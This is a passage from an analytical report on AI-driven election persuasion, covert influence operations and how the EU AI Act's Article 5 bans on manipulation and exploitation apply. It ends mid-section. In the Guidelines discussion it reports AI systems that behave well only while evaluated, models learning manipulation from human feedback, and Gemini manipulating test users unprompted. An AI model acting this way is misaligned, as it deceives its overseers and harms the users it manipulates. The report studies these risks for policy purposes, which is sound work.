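| People reached | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Engage | 1%, or 20,000 | 40%, or 800,000 |
| Change their vote | 4%, or 800 | 1%, or 8,000 |
| Still changed on polling day | a third, or 267 | a third, or 2,667 |
| Left after counter-persuasion | half, or 133 | half, or 1,333 |

The assistant is a quarter as persuasive as the chatbot but changes ten times as many votes. Even so, if every change takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, the gap between them moves by about 2,700 votes, or less than 0.03% of the electorate. If all ten million voters asked the assistant about the election, the gap would move by about 33,000 votes, or a third of a percentage point, which is more than the winning margin in some elections.

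Reach and engagement affect the result most because they vary far more than the other factors. In the experiments, the share of people reporting a new voting intention differed between countries by a factor of about 2.5. The share of an effect that persisted differed by a factor of under three, depending on how long the researchers waited to measure it again. Engagement could easily be a hundred times higher for an assistant that people open with a question in mind than for a link from a stranger.

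Reach can vary even more. OpenAI found that a Russian user had generated six tweets with a single prompt and that six different accounts had posted them. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, more than 2,600 times as many as a tweet from an account with 827 followers, which got 57. An operator would gain much more from using the larger account than from doubling the persuasiveness of its model.

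The formula assumes that the people who engage are typical, but many of them may already agree with the campaign. Those people add no new votes, although the petition experiments suggest that a chatbot could get them to act. The formula also counts each person separately, so it leaves out the effect of people passing on what they heard. That makes it a poor guide to swarms, which are supposed to influence people who only see that others appear to agree. Finally, it spreads the changed votes evenly, while a competent campaign would concentrate on places where the race is close.

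### What influence operations have achieved

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The scale measures how far an operation's content spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. A 3 means the content reached several communities on several platforms, and a 4 means it got into mainstream media.

Most operations that OpenAI tracks score a 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). The table shows some of the more successful ones, which OpenAI disclosed in February and October 2026.

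| Operation | Measured reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for Rybar, a Russian propaganda network | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from the same prompt | High 3 |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers and under ten reactions to a typical post; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; 53 articles online under the name of an apparently invented academic | Low 4 |
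| Seven fake journalists, run from Iran | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; few likes or replies on social media | 4 |
| Fake research centre in Latin America, run by Russians | False claims that prompted fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The operations rated 4 or 5 mostly succeeded by getting into outlets that already had readers. One publication that ran the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), though presumably far fewer people read the planted articles.

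The Russian research centre, which got the highest rating, hired people in Latin America to write most of its material. They apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT for material such as fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they circulated a recording in which a supposed water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. The government's denial shows that the rumour had spread, but not how many people believed it. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, judged that both the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

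Size alone has not been enough to attract an audience. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose status reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead with other tools. Its YouTube videos got at most four views each, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, got 108 views. Moderation was part of the reason. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

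These cases are only the ones that somebody caught, and a successful covert operation might not appear in any of these reports. OpenAI can monitor its own users, but the Chinese operation also ran DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation exposed by Anthropic to a group that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier, so a ban may just send people to a competitor. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding that its product made little difference. Government monitoring may also be getting weaker. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes declining cooperation between American federal, state and industry bodies before the midterms.

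### The 2026 American midterms

Xinhua reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads worth over $137 million in the November 2026 US midterms, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 election cycle. The project thinks the $137 million figure is too low because AI is hard to detect. Most of an advertising budget usually pays for placement, so these campaigns were mainly buying reach, which covert operations struggle to get.

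Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes videos in which fake celebrities urged people not to vote for Democrats. It reports that two senior Democrats on congressional intelligence committees said Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates.

The Republicans nevertheless suffered heavy losses, and Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, won his race. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The results make a large effect in the Republicans' favour unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Talarico might have won by more without the fake video, and finding out would require comparing similar voters who did and did not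 see it.

Voters also used chatbots less than the publicity might suggest. Pew's 8% is lower than the share of voters, one in five, who planned to use AI to research a race in a survey by a political consultants' foundation. Twice that proportion had received election details through an AI search summary, which people can see without choosing to consult an AI. Bode and Groome describe research by Jonathan Nagler, who found that between 5% and 18% of queries in his collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most asked for facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer asked whom to vote for.

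The assistants did reasonably well on factual questions. Kevin Greene at Princeton found that most answers about how and where to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. Tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most of them couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Widely used assistants can correct false beliefs as well as spread them, so their effect on an election could be good or bad.

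### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Sceptics argue that AI changes little by making propaganda easier to produce, because supply was never the main constraint. There was plenty of misleading material before AI, and most people ignored it because they were busy, distrusted the source or weren't interested. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, similarly told reporters in 2024 that without a credible way of getting content in front of people, "you're going to struggle getting it across", as LAist reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations it had shut down.

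Bengio and colleagues add that persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory because people have more to lose by being wrong about something that affects their lives, and because they hear competing views. They also report that only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. They conclude that there is limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or more effective than human manipulation.

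In 2016, before generative AI, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of what they posted, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as an example of the limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow to adapt, and they expect AI to overcome these limits. This is only partly convincing, because if so few people saw most of the posts, writing ten times as many might have just given the same people more to read.

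The better reply to the sceptics is that swarms and conversational agents don't depend on distribution the way a post does. A fake persona can join a community, spend months making friends there and bring up politics later. People choose to use an assistant and often trust it already, so it needs no separate distribution. The 1% figure doesn't settle this, because it counts content flagged on social media, which excludes private conversations with chatbots.

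So far there is more evidence of this in fraud than in politics. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that bought social media ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered those who clicked and sent them to Telegram, where human scammers and automated messages drew them into ever larger payments. The scammers' records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

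This worked because a scam can make money from a few hundred victims, even if almost everyone ignores the ads. An election campaign with the same response rate would fail, as the covert chatbot in the table shows. Low engagement therefore protects much better against political manipulation than against fraud, and we can infer little about elections from the fairly strong evidence that AI scams succeed.

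The sceptics have been mostly right about AI-generated posts and videos. Their argument is much weaker for a widely used assistant, which already has its users' attention and trust, and there is little field evidence on such assistants. There is even less on swarms, because people closely managed the influence operations described above and none clearly fits Schroeder's definition. Bengio and colleagues think the risk could rise sharply as people come to depend on AI, or could level off because of real-world complications. To find out which, researchers would have to spend months following users of assistants with different leanings, and they would need the AI companies' data.

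## What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits, condition by condition

Article 5 of the EU AI Act opens with two prohibitions that have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, covers AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's decisions. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, covers systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans apply only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

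### From subliminal messages to deception

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was much narrower. It would have banned "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" only if they were used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour and were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The ban would probably not have covered the bank's loan chatbot, because Ana can read every word it writes and loses only money. The Future of Life Institute (2022) noted that the Commission thought other laws might deal with the rest.

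Grady (2022) objected even to this in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*. He argued that fears of AI mind control were unfounded, that other laws already protected people and that the ban would hold back legitimate uses of AI. But if subliminal messages are mostly a myth, a ban on them alone would protect hardly anyone. That is an equally good reason to drop the ban or to widen it, and lawmakers widened it.

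An intermediate draft replaced "in order to" with wording that also covered unintended effects. In June 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote, members backed a longer list of amendments by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The manipulation ban in the final text differs from the 2021 version in five main ways:

| Part of the ban | 2021 proposal | Final text |
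|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to behaviour | Used in order to distort it | Has the objective or the effect of distorting it |
| People affected | A person | A person or a group |
| Kind of distortion | Not specified | Appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant, including financial |

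The longer list of techniques extended the ban to influence that people can perceive, such as a chatbot's lies, and the word "effect" extended it to systems that nobody designed to manipulate. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says that Parliament added financial harm and that the changes broadened and clarified the ban.

Two of the changes also narrow the ban. Under the 2021 wording, even a small physical or psychological harm could have been enough, and there was no need to prove that the victim's ability to make an informed decision had suffered. The amendments did little to address critics' complaint that the first draft was vague. They added "purposefully manipulative" and "deceptive" to the text, and the Act defines neither these terms nor "subliminal".

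### How the Commission reads the ban

The European Commission tried to fill these gaps two days after the bans took effect, with its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

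The Commission does not appear to have revised the Guidelines since then. In 2026 lawmakers amended Article 5 to also prohibit AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The 2025 Guidelines do not cover these prohibitions, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on them and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

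The manipulation ban and the exploitation ban both require a change in somebody's behaviour. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a review of the list of banned practices, concluded that neither ban covered fake images of people, because the systems that make them do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. Such an image can ruin someone's life without changing anything that person does. This gap was the reason for adding new prohibitions.

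The Commission wants authorities to interpret all the prohibitions narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. High fines are a good reason for caution, but the seriousness of the violations seems to be a reason to interpret the prohibitions broadly. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 had asked for this in *Human rights must be at the heart of the upcoming Commission guidelines*, arguing that the prohibitions exist to prevent harm.

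Under the Guidelines, the manipulation ban applies only if four conditions hold at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide something they otherwise would not have.
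4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth condition.

### Supplying or using the system

A company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU as part of its business. This applies whether or not customers pay, and whether they download the system or use it online. Putting a system into service includes building one for the company's own use, as a bank might do for its website. The European Commission reads "use" broadly, to include misuse that nobody could have foreseen.

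The ban therefore binds both providers and deployers. If the software firm's contract forbids manipulation and the bank manipulates its customers anyway, the contract doesn't excuse the bank. The firm must not supply a system that is reasonably likely to manipulate people in a prohibited way, and the Commission expects it to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The same rules apply to general-purpose chatbots. On paper, they also apply to providers and deployers outside the EU, such as a company in California or a propaganda office in Moscow, if people in the EU use the system's output.

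Some activities fall outside the Act. Researchers may study manipulative chatbots before release, but they must follow the Act's rules if they test them in real-world conditions. Private individuals have no duties as deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes, but criminals cannot claim this exception. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. An intelligence service that used AI for a covert influence campaign might try to rely on this exclusion.

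### Which techniques count

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and voices hidden under other sounds. They also include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. The loan chatbot does something similar when it talks only about the €208 instalment, so its technique might count as subliminal even though people can see everything in its messages.

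The Commission's general description is broader still, covering techniques that can influence people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. Few people know how an advertisement influences them, so the description could cover almost any marketing if authorities took it literally. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the reference to values and opinions highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply.

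Purposefully manipulative techniques are those whose design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult moment. They can also be open, because one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes that precede its articles) extends the ban to cases where people notice the attempt but can't control or resist it. The chatbot that reminds Ana every morning of her promise to her daughter can therefore be manipulative under the Act if she can't resist the pressure, although Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would not call that manipulation.

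The Commission gives two main examples of manipulative techniques: background sounds or images that make users anxious, and highly persuasive messages based on someone's personal data. It adds that in both cases the influence must create significant harm. This repeats the fourth condition without clarifying which personalised messages are manipulative.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. One example in the Guidelines is a chatbot that poses as a friend or relative. Another is an AI system that recognises when it is being evaluated, behaves well during the evaluation and returns to its old behaviour afterwards.

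### Why nobody has to intend it

The Commission reads the ban as also covering systems that manipulate or deceive people without any human intending it, even though the text says "purposefully". A model can pick up manipulative techniques from training data that contains many examples of them. It can also learn them from human feedback, because training rewards answers people rate highly, and people may rate a manipulative answer above an honest one.

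This would cover the bank's chatbot if it tried thousands of phrasings and came to use frightening ones because they sold more loans, even if the bank did not intend to frighten or harm its customers.

Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission also says that a chatbot that sometimes makes things up may not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if nobody intends or deploys it for sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises this as an exemption for providers that have warned users, but the Commission asks for more than a warning.

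Incidental manipulation is hard to tell apart from the learned kind. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini sometimes manipulated people without being instructed to, and a provider that has seen such results can hardly claim it didn't expect the behaviour. Under the Guidelines, much would then depend on how the provider responded. An authority would be judging the provider's care more than anyone's purpose, which is close to Klenk's idea of manipulation as a kind of carelessness.

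### When influence distorts a decision

The third condition requires a substantial effect on behaviour. The Commission considers a decision informed only if people understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may be affecting them.

The ban requires both a changed decision and an impaired ability to make it. In the British petition experiments, chats with an AI led many people to sign who otherwise would not have. If the AI had given them only honest reasons, their ability to decide would have been intact, and perhaps better than before, so the ban would not have applied.

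The distortion can be an objective of the provider, the deployer or the system itself. Companies will seldom state such an objective in the instructions for use, but this condition is also met if distortion is a likely effect of the system, even if it hasn't happened yet. The European Commission gives the example of a wellness chatbot whose provider wants to help people stay healthy, but which exploits users' weaknesses and urges them to exercise without resting or drinking water. The ban applies if some users can be expected to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and the provider has not taken proper precautions.

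The idea of distortion comes from a consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under that law, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect a consumer's decision. The Court of Justice has ruled that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. If authorities apply the AI Act in the same way, the bank can't defend its chatbot by pointing out that the instalment really is €208.

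The manipulation ban also borrows from consumer law the idea of an "average" individual, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group that the system targets. This is a legal judgement rather than a statistical test, so no set percentage of users has to fall for the technique. In 2024, in a case involving the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

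This test works badly when a system adapts its influence to one person. If the chatbot has learned that Ana dreads breaking down at night, its warnings about dark roads may work on her but not on the average borrower. The Commission therefore lets authorities consider the effect on a specific individual where an assessment based on the average person would be too difficult or ineffective, and it gives highly personalised manipulation as an example. This exception matters more for an assistant that someone has used for a year than for a chatbot with a few personal details.

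The condition fits slow changes of mind less well. The Commission accepts that a technique can distort how people form opinions and beliefs, but the Act refers to behaviour and a decision. Suppose an assistant gradually changes what someone values, and the person later makes choices that match the new values. It would be hard to identify the decision that the assistant distorted, or to say what an informed decision would have been.

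### Where persuasion remains lawful

The manipulation ban does not apply to lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as being open about the AI system's aims and workings, giving accurate information and leaving people free to evaluate it. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. For example, a company is using persuasion if it analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better, but it is manipulating them if it secretly reads their emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

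Consent can also matter. The Commission does not regard it as manipulation when language learners knowingly choose an app that uses subliminal techniques to help them learn faster. Doctors may also use subliminal techniques in treatment if they follow medical standards and have the patient's explicit consent. Advertising is not in itself manipulative, and the Commission treats compliance with other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion.

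Few real persuaders fit this description. The Commission expects persuasion to align the interests of both sides, but a car dealer and a customer want different prices, and neither manipulates the other by bargaining honestly. A typical advertisement doesn't list the product's drawbacks. Most such influence is still lawful under Article 5 because it doesn't meet all four conditions of the ban. So a wide range of influence falls between the Commission's ideal of persuasion and the manipulation the Act prohibits, and the narrow reading of the ban makes that range wider. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions set a high threshold and contain some highly subjective elements.

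### Exploiting vulnerable people

The exploitation ban also has four conditions, but the second concerns the victim instead of the technique. The system must exploit a vulnerability that people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Lawmakers added social and economic situations during the negotiations.

Age covers everyone under 18 as well as older people, who may have reduced cognitive capacity or struggle with new technology. Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A specific social or economic situation is usually long-term, such as extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic or religious minority. The Commission thinks it can also include temporary unemployment, excessive debt or migration status, but not loneliness, because anyone can be lonely.

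This ban should be easier to apply than the manipulation ban because an authority does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The law presumes that the vulnerability has already reduced that ability. The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach when harm to vulnerable people is uncertain, which is in tension with its general call for a narrow reading.

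Suppose the bank's chatbot picks out people who are deep in debt and offers them the five-year loan because they tend to accept. If it states every cost truthfully and uses no tricks, the manipulation ban probably doesn't apply, but the exploitation ban still could. In a similar example in the Guidelines, an algorithm targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. A bank may still consider a customer's age or finances when it offers loans, if it complies with the relevant laws and designs the system to protect vulnerable customers.

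A system that disadvantages poor people by accident does not automatically exploit them under the ban. It may do so if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but fails to correct it. Targeting people by the brand of their phone or how often they travel doesn't count, because these are poor indicators of a specific social or economic situation.

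When both bans could apply, the authority has to decide which feature of the case is dominant. A trick that works regardless of any particular vulnerability falls under the manipulation ban, and one aimed at a vulnerable group falls under the exploitation ban.

### Three cases

The following hypothetical cases show how the manipulation ban might apply. The answers are predictions, because the Commission says authorities must judge each case on its facts.

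| Condition | Voice-cloning scam | Companion chatbot | Political chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply or use | A criminal uses a voice tool | A company supplies an app | A party deploys a chatbot |
| Technique | Deceptive: it imitates a relative | Probably manipulative: it pleads with users to stay | Arguably deceptive: it mixes false claims with true ones |
| Distortion | Clear | Depends on how far users can still choose to leave | Doubtful |
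| Significant harm | Depends on the loss | Possible, especially to mental health | Hard to identify |

A criminal clones Ana's voice from a video, rings her 78-year-old father and uses the clone to tell him that she has had an accident and needs €6,000 at once. He transfers the money. The Guidelines give almost the same example of a deceptive technique. He would not have paid a stranger, so the deception clearly distorted his behaviour, and the loss is probably significant for a pensioner. If the criminal chose him because older people are easier to deceive, the exploitation ban fits better.

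It is less clear whether the company that supplied the voice tool also broke the law. That depends on whether such scams were a reasonably likely use of the tool and whether the company took the precautions it could. Voice cloning itself remains legal. In its 2026 review, the European Commission considered a suggestion to ban voice clones in consumer apps and decided they did not meet the threshold for prohibition. Fraud was already a crime before the AI Act, so in cases like this Article 5 mainly adds the duty on suppliers.

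A company offers a companion chatbot that remembers everything its users tell it. The company trained it to keep people talking, and it has learned to plead with them when they try to leave. Users know that it is software, and the company never asked for the pleading, but the ban doesn't require secrecy or intent.

The European Commission describes two companion apps, one prohibited and one not. The prohibited app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent, and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The other uses a human-like design to be more appealing and keep people engaged, but without practices likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy attachment. A company could sincerely believe it had built the harmless kind and find out otherwise only from what happened to its users. The pleading makes this case easier, because it is a technique an inspector can observe and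 the company can remove.

The distortion would be less obvious, because it would be spread over many small decisions, such as staying for another ten minutes or cancelling dinner with a friend, instead of a single bad one. The Commission does allow for addiction-like behaviour, where the harm may take a long time to appear. But an average user might close the app, so an authority would probably need to rely on the exception for specific individuals.

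The exploitation ban protects a 14-year-old but not a lonely adult, because it doesn't cover loneliness. In the child's case, an authority would not have to show that the app impaired the child's ability to make an informed decision. One of the European Commission's examples of exploitation is a system that imitates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children. Several respondents to its consultation wanted stricter rules for AI companions and mental health chatbots. The Commission replied that Article 5 may already cover the most harmful ones, and that it would monitor the rest.

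**The political chatbot.** Before an election, a party runs a chatbot clearly labeled as an AI working for the party. It makes 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, matching Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates for the most persuasive chatbot.

Voters can learn from the label that they are talking to a machine, but not which claims are false. The Commission regards labels as a way of reducing deception, but accepts that a labelled system can still fall under the ban. Its leniency towards chatbots that make things up probably wouldn't help the party, because that leniency doesn't extend to sensitive areas such as elections. If the party knows about the errors and carries on, there is a fairly strong case that the technique is deceptive.

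The distortion would be much harder to establish. In the experiments, false claims seemed to persuade people no better than true ones. The party could therefore argue that an accurate chatbot would have won the same votes, so the falsehoods changed nobody's decision. An authority might reply that a voter who has just heard six or seven false claims cannot make an informed decision. That may well be true, but the ban also requires a decision that the voter would not otherwise have made. The authority could instead argue that the number of claims is manipulative, because nobody can check 22 of them in a few minutes. This argument seems weak under a narrow reading, since the chatbot offers arguments that people are free to ignore.

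In its review, the European Commission accepted that the existing bans may cover some of the AI used for political disinformation if every condition is met, but it declined to recommend a separate ban on AI-generated personas in political messaging. The case against a party's chatbot would be stronger if it had no label and posed as an undecided neighbour, because some voters would not listen if they knew it worked for the party.

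## Proving significant harm and its cause

If an authority proved that the party's chatbot had distorted people's votes, it would still have to show that the distorted votes caused significant harm, or were reasonably likely to. The AI Act doesn't define significant harm, but the European Commission interprets the term in its Guidelines. That interpretation is much easier to apply to a person who loses their savings or their life than to an electorate whose vote shifts by a percentage point.

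### Which harms count

The main types of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Physical harm includes injury, death and damage to property. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that encourages users to kill themselves or to attack a minority. Psychological harm is damage to mental health or emotional well-being. It is harder to measure and can build up for a long time before anyone notices. Financial and economic harm ranges from losing money in a fraud to losing access to financial services.

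One harm often leads to another, and an authority can consider them together. An addictive app may make someone anxious, and the anxiety may disrupt their sleep and eventually damage their health. A pensioner who puts her savings into a fraudulent scheme may lose money, fall into debt and become depressed.

Harm to society is less clearly covered than harm to individuals. The Commission says only that broader societal harms may compound individual ones in certain cases, and a footnote refers to the Act's aim of protecting democracy and the rule of law. None of its examples of significant harm under the manipulation ban involves an election. The closest example, given under the exploitation ban, is a chatbot that radicalises people in a poor community by feeding them misinformation or hate speech, which may lead to violence and deaths. But those deaths would already count as physical harm.

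### How serious the harm has to be

The European Commission suggests five factors for deciding whether harm is significant. The table applies them to the bank whose chatbot steered Ana and a million other customers into a five-year car loan that cost about €1,000 more than the three-year one.

| Factor | What the authority considers | The bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the observable effects are, taken together | About €1,000 in extra interest, and perhaps some worry |
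| Context and cumulative effects | The person's existing situation, and the sum of repeated actions | Worse for a customer already in debt, or if the bank does the same with every loan |
| Scale and intensity | How many people the harm reaches, and how strongly | A million customers, who lose about €1 billion between them |
| Vulnerability | Whether the victims include children, older people or people with disabilities | Ana is not in these groups, but some customers are |
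| Duration and reversibility | Whether the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it | Five years of payments, which the bank could refund |

The large total supports the case, but the Commission also says that the effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case". Read literally, this means that a million small losses never add up to a significant one. Scale could make a harm worse only if it was already significant for each person. The bank would argue that each person's loss is too small to count, because €1,000 over five years is about €17 a month.

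Other passages in the Guidelines make significant harm easier to establish. The Commission tells authorities to consider scale even for minor injuries such as bruises, which suggests that the number of people affected could decide a borderline case. It also tells them to take account of "systemic, indirect adverse impacts" as well as direct harm. A court could use these passages to find against the bank, or the sentence about individuals to find for it.

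The cases the Commission cites for its five factors are about protected nature sites. In one, *Sweetman* (2013), a planned road near Galway in Ireland would have destroyed about 1.5 of a site's 270 hectares of limestone pavement. The EU's Court of Justice held that permanently losing even part of such a habitat can damage the site as a whole. By the same reasoning, an authority could assess a covert campaign's effect on an electorate instead of its effect on each voter. The Commission doesn't take the analogy that far, and its sentence about individual effects supports the opposite approach.

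Some manipulation falls outside the ban because its effects are mild or welcome. The European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting is stressful, but the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Companies may also send their staff fake phishing emails as training, even though the emails exploit cognitive biases and the staff don't know they are fake. In the terms used earlier, both cases may involve process harm, but neither is likely to lead to serious outcome harm.

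### What the Commission accepts as a cause

The Commission requires a "plausible/reasonably likely" causal link, though "reasonably likely" seems to mean a higher probability than "plausible". It gives no percentage for either term, but wants an objective judgement based on accepted scientific and technical criteria and on what is known about the system's real-life effects.

The European Commission says that a system's opacity may also affect the conclusion, but doesn't explain in which direction. It would be perverse if a company could defend itself by building a system that nobody understands.

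The authority also has to consider whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and what they did to prevent it. The Commission encourages companies to be open about what a system can and cannot do, give users control over it, comply with other relevant laws and follow good industry practice. A company that has done all this is in a much stronger position, even if someone is harmed.

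How foreseeable an AI system's harm is depends heavily on whether we consider one user or all of them. Language models sometimes invent facts, and no provider can predict which user will receive a made-up dose for which medicine. But if a provider finds in testing that one medical answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong, and users ask a million medical questions a day, it can predict about a thousand dangerous answers a day. Since the Act is meant to prevent harm, it seems right to judge foreseeability across all users.

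Harm doesn't count if it comes from outside causes that the provider could neither foresee nor control. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their life that the provider knows nothing about. This is reasonable when the chatbot played no part, but the Guidelines are less helpful when a chatbot makes an existing depression worse, which is probably more common. A provider with millions of users can be certain that some of them are depressed, even if it can't know which ones.

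### Two million voters

The same gap between one person and a population makes it difficult to attribute changed votes to AI. Suppose the party's chatbot reaches two million voters during a campaign, and 11% of them (220,000) change their vote. If 10% (200,000) would have done so anyway, the chatbot is responsible for about 20,000 changed votes. The one-point increase is a generous assumption because it applies to everyone the chatbot reached, including people who ignored it.

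Marta is one of the 220,000 who changed. The probability that she did so because of the chatbot is

*20,000 ÷ 220,000 = 1 in 11, or about 9%*

We can't tell from these figures whether she is one of the 20,000 or the 200,000. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot never talked anyone out of changing their vote. If it did, it must have caused more than 20,000 other people to change theirs to produce the same total, and the probability that it changed Marta's vote would be higher than 1 in 11.

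Whether this is enough depends on what the law asks.

| What someone has to prove | Would the figures be enough? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot changed Marta's vote, beyond reasonable doubt (criminal law) | No |
| The chatbot more likely than not changed Marta's vote (the usual test for damages in English-speaking countries) | No: 9%, when the test requires over 50% |
| It is plausible or reasonably likely that the chatbot changed some people's votes (Article 5) | Yes, if the figures are reliable |
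| The changed votes did, or probably would do, significant harm to individuals (Article 5) | Probably not |

German courts generally require more than a bare probability in civil cases, so Marta would do no better there. For her to pass the "more likely than not" test on statistics alone, the chatbot would have to more than double the rate at which people change their votes, from 10% to over 20%. Evidence about Marta herself could make up for weaker statistics. If her chat history shows that she had supported the same party for thirty years and gave it up minutes after reading a false claim, the probability that the chatbot changed her vote is much higher than 1 in 11.

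Reliable figures would be hard to get. A randomised trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 11%. An authority is unlikely to run a trial of that size during an election. The party or its supplier might have suitable data if they tested the chatbot on some voters before showing it to the rest.

This case probably falls outside the ban mainly because changing one's vote isn't a physical, psychological or financial injury, rather than because the affected voters can't be identified. Suppose the chatbot sold worthless investments instead, with the same percentages, and each buyer lost €5,000. The 20,000 extra victims would lose €100 million in total, and still nobody could say which of the 220,000 buyers they were. An authority could impose a fine without knowing their names. It is enough that the chatbot was reasonably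 likely to lead people into losses of that size, because a loss of €5,000 is significant for most of those who suffer it.

An authority might look for other victims, since the ban also covers significant harm to "another person or group of persons". It could argue that the chatbot harmed a candidate who narrowly lost because of it and so lost a job. This could work in a tight contest, since 20,000 switched votes can overturn a lead of nearly 40,000, although it seems odd to protect an election by treating a politician's lost job as the harm. The authority could also argue that a minority might suffer under the government that the chatbot helped to elect, but that harm depends on what the government does months or years later, which the party would call an outside cause.

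### Harm that adds up

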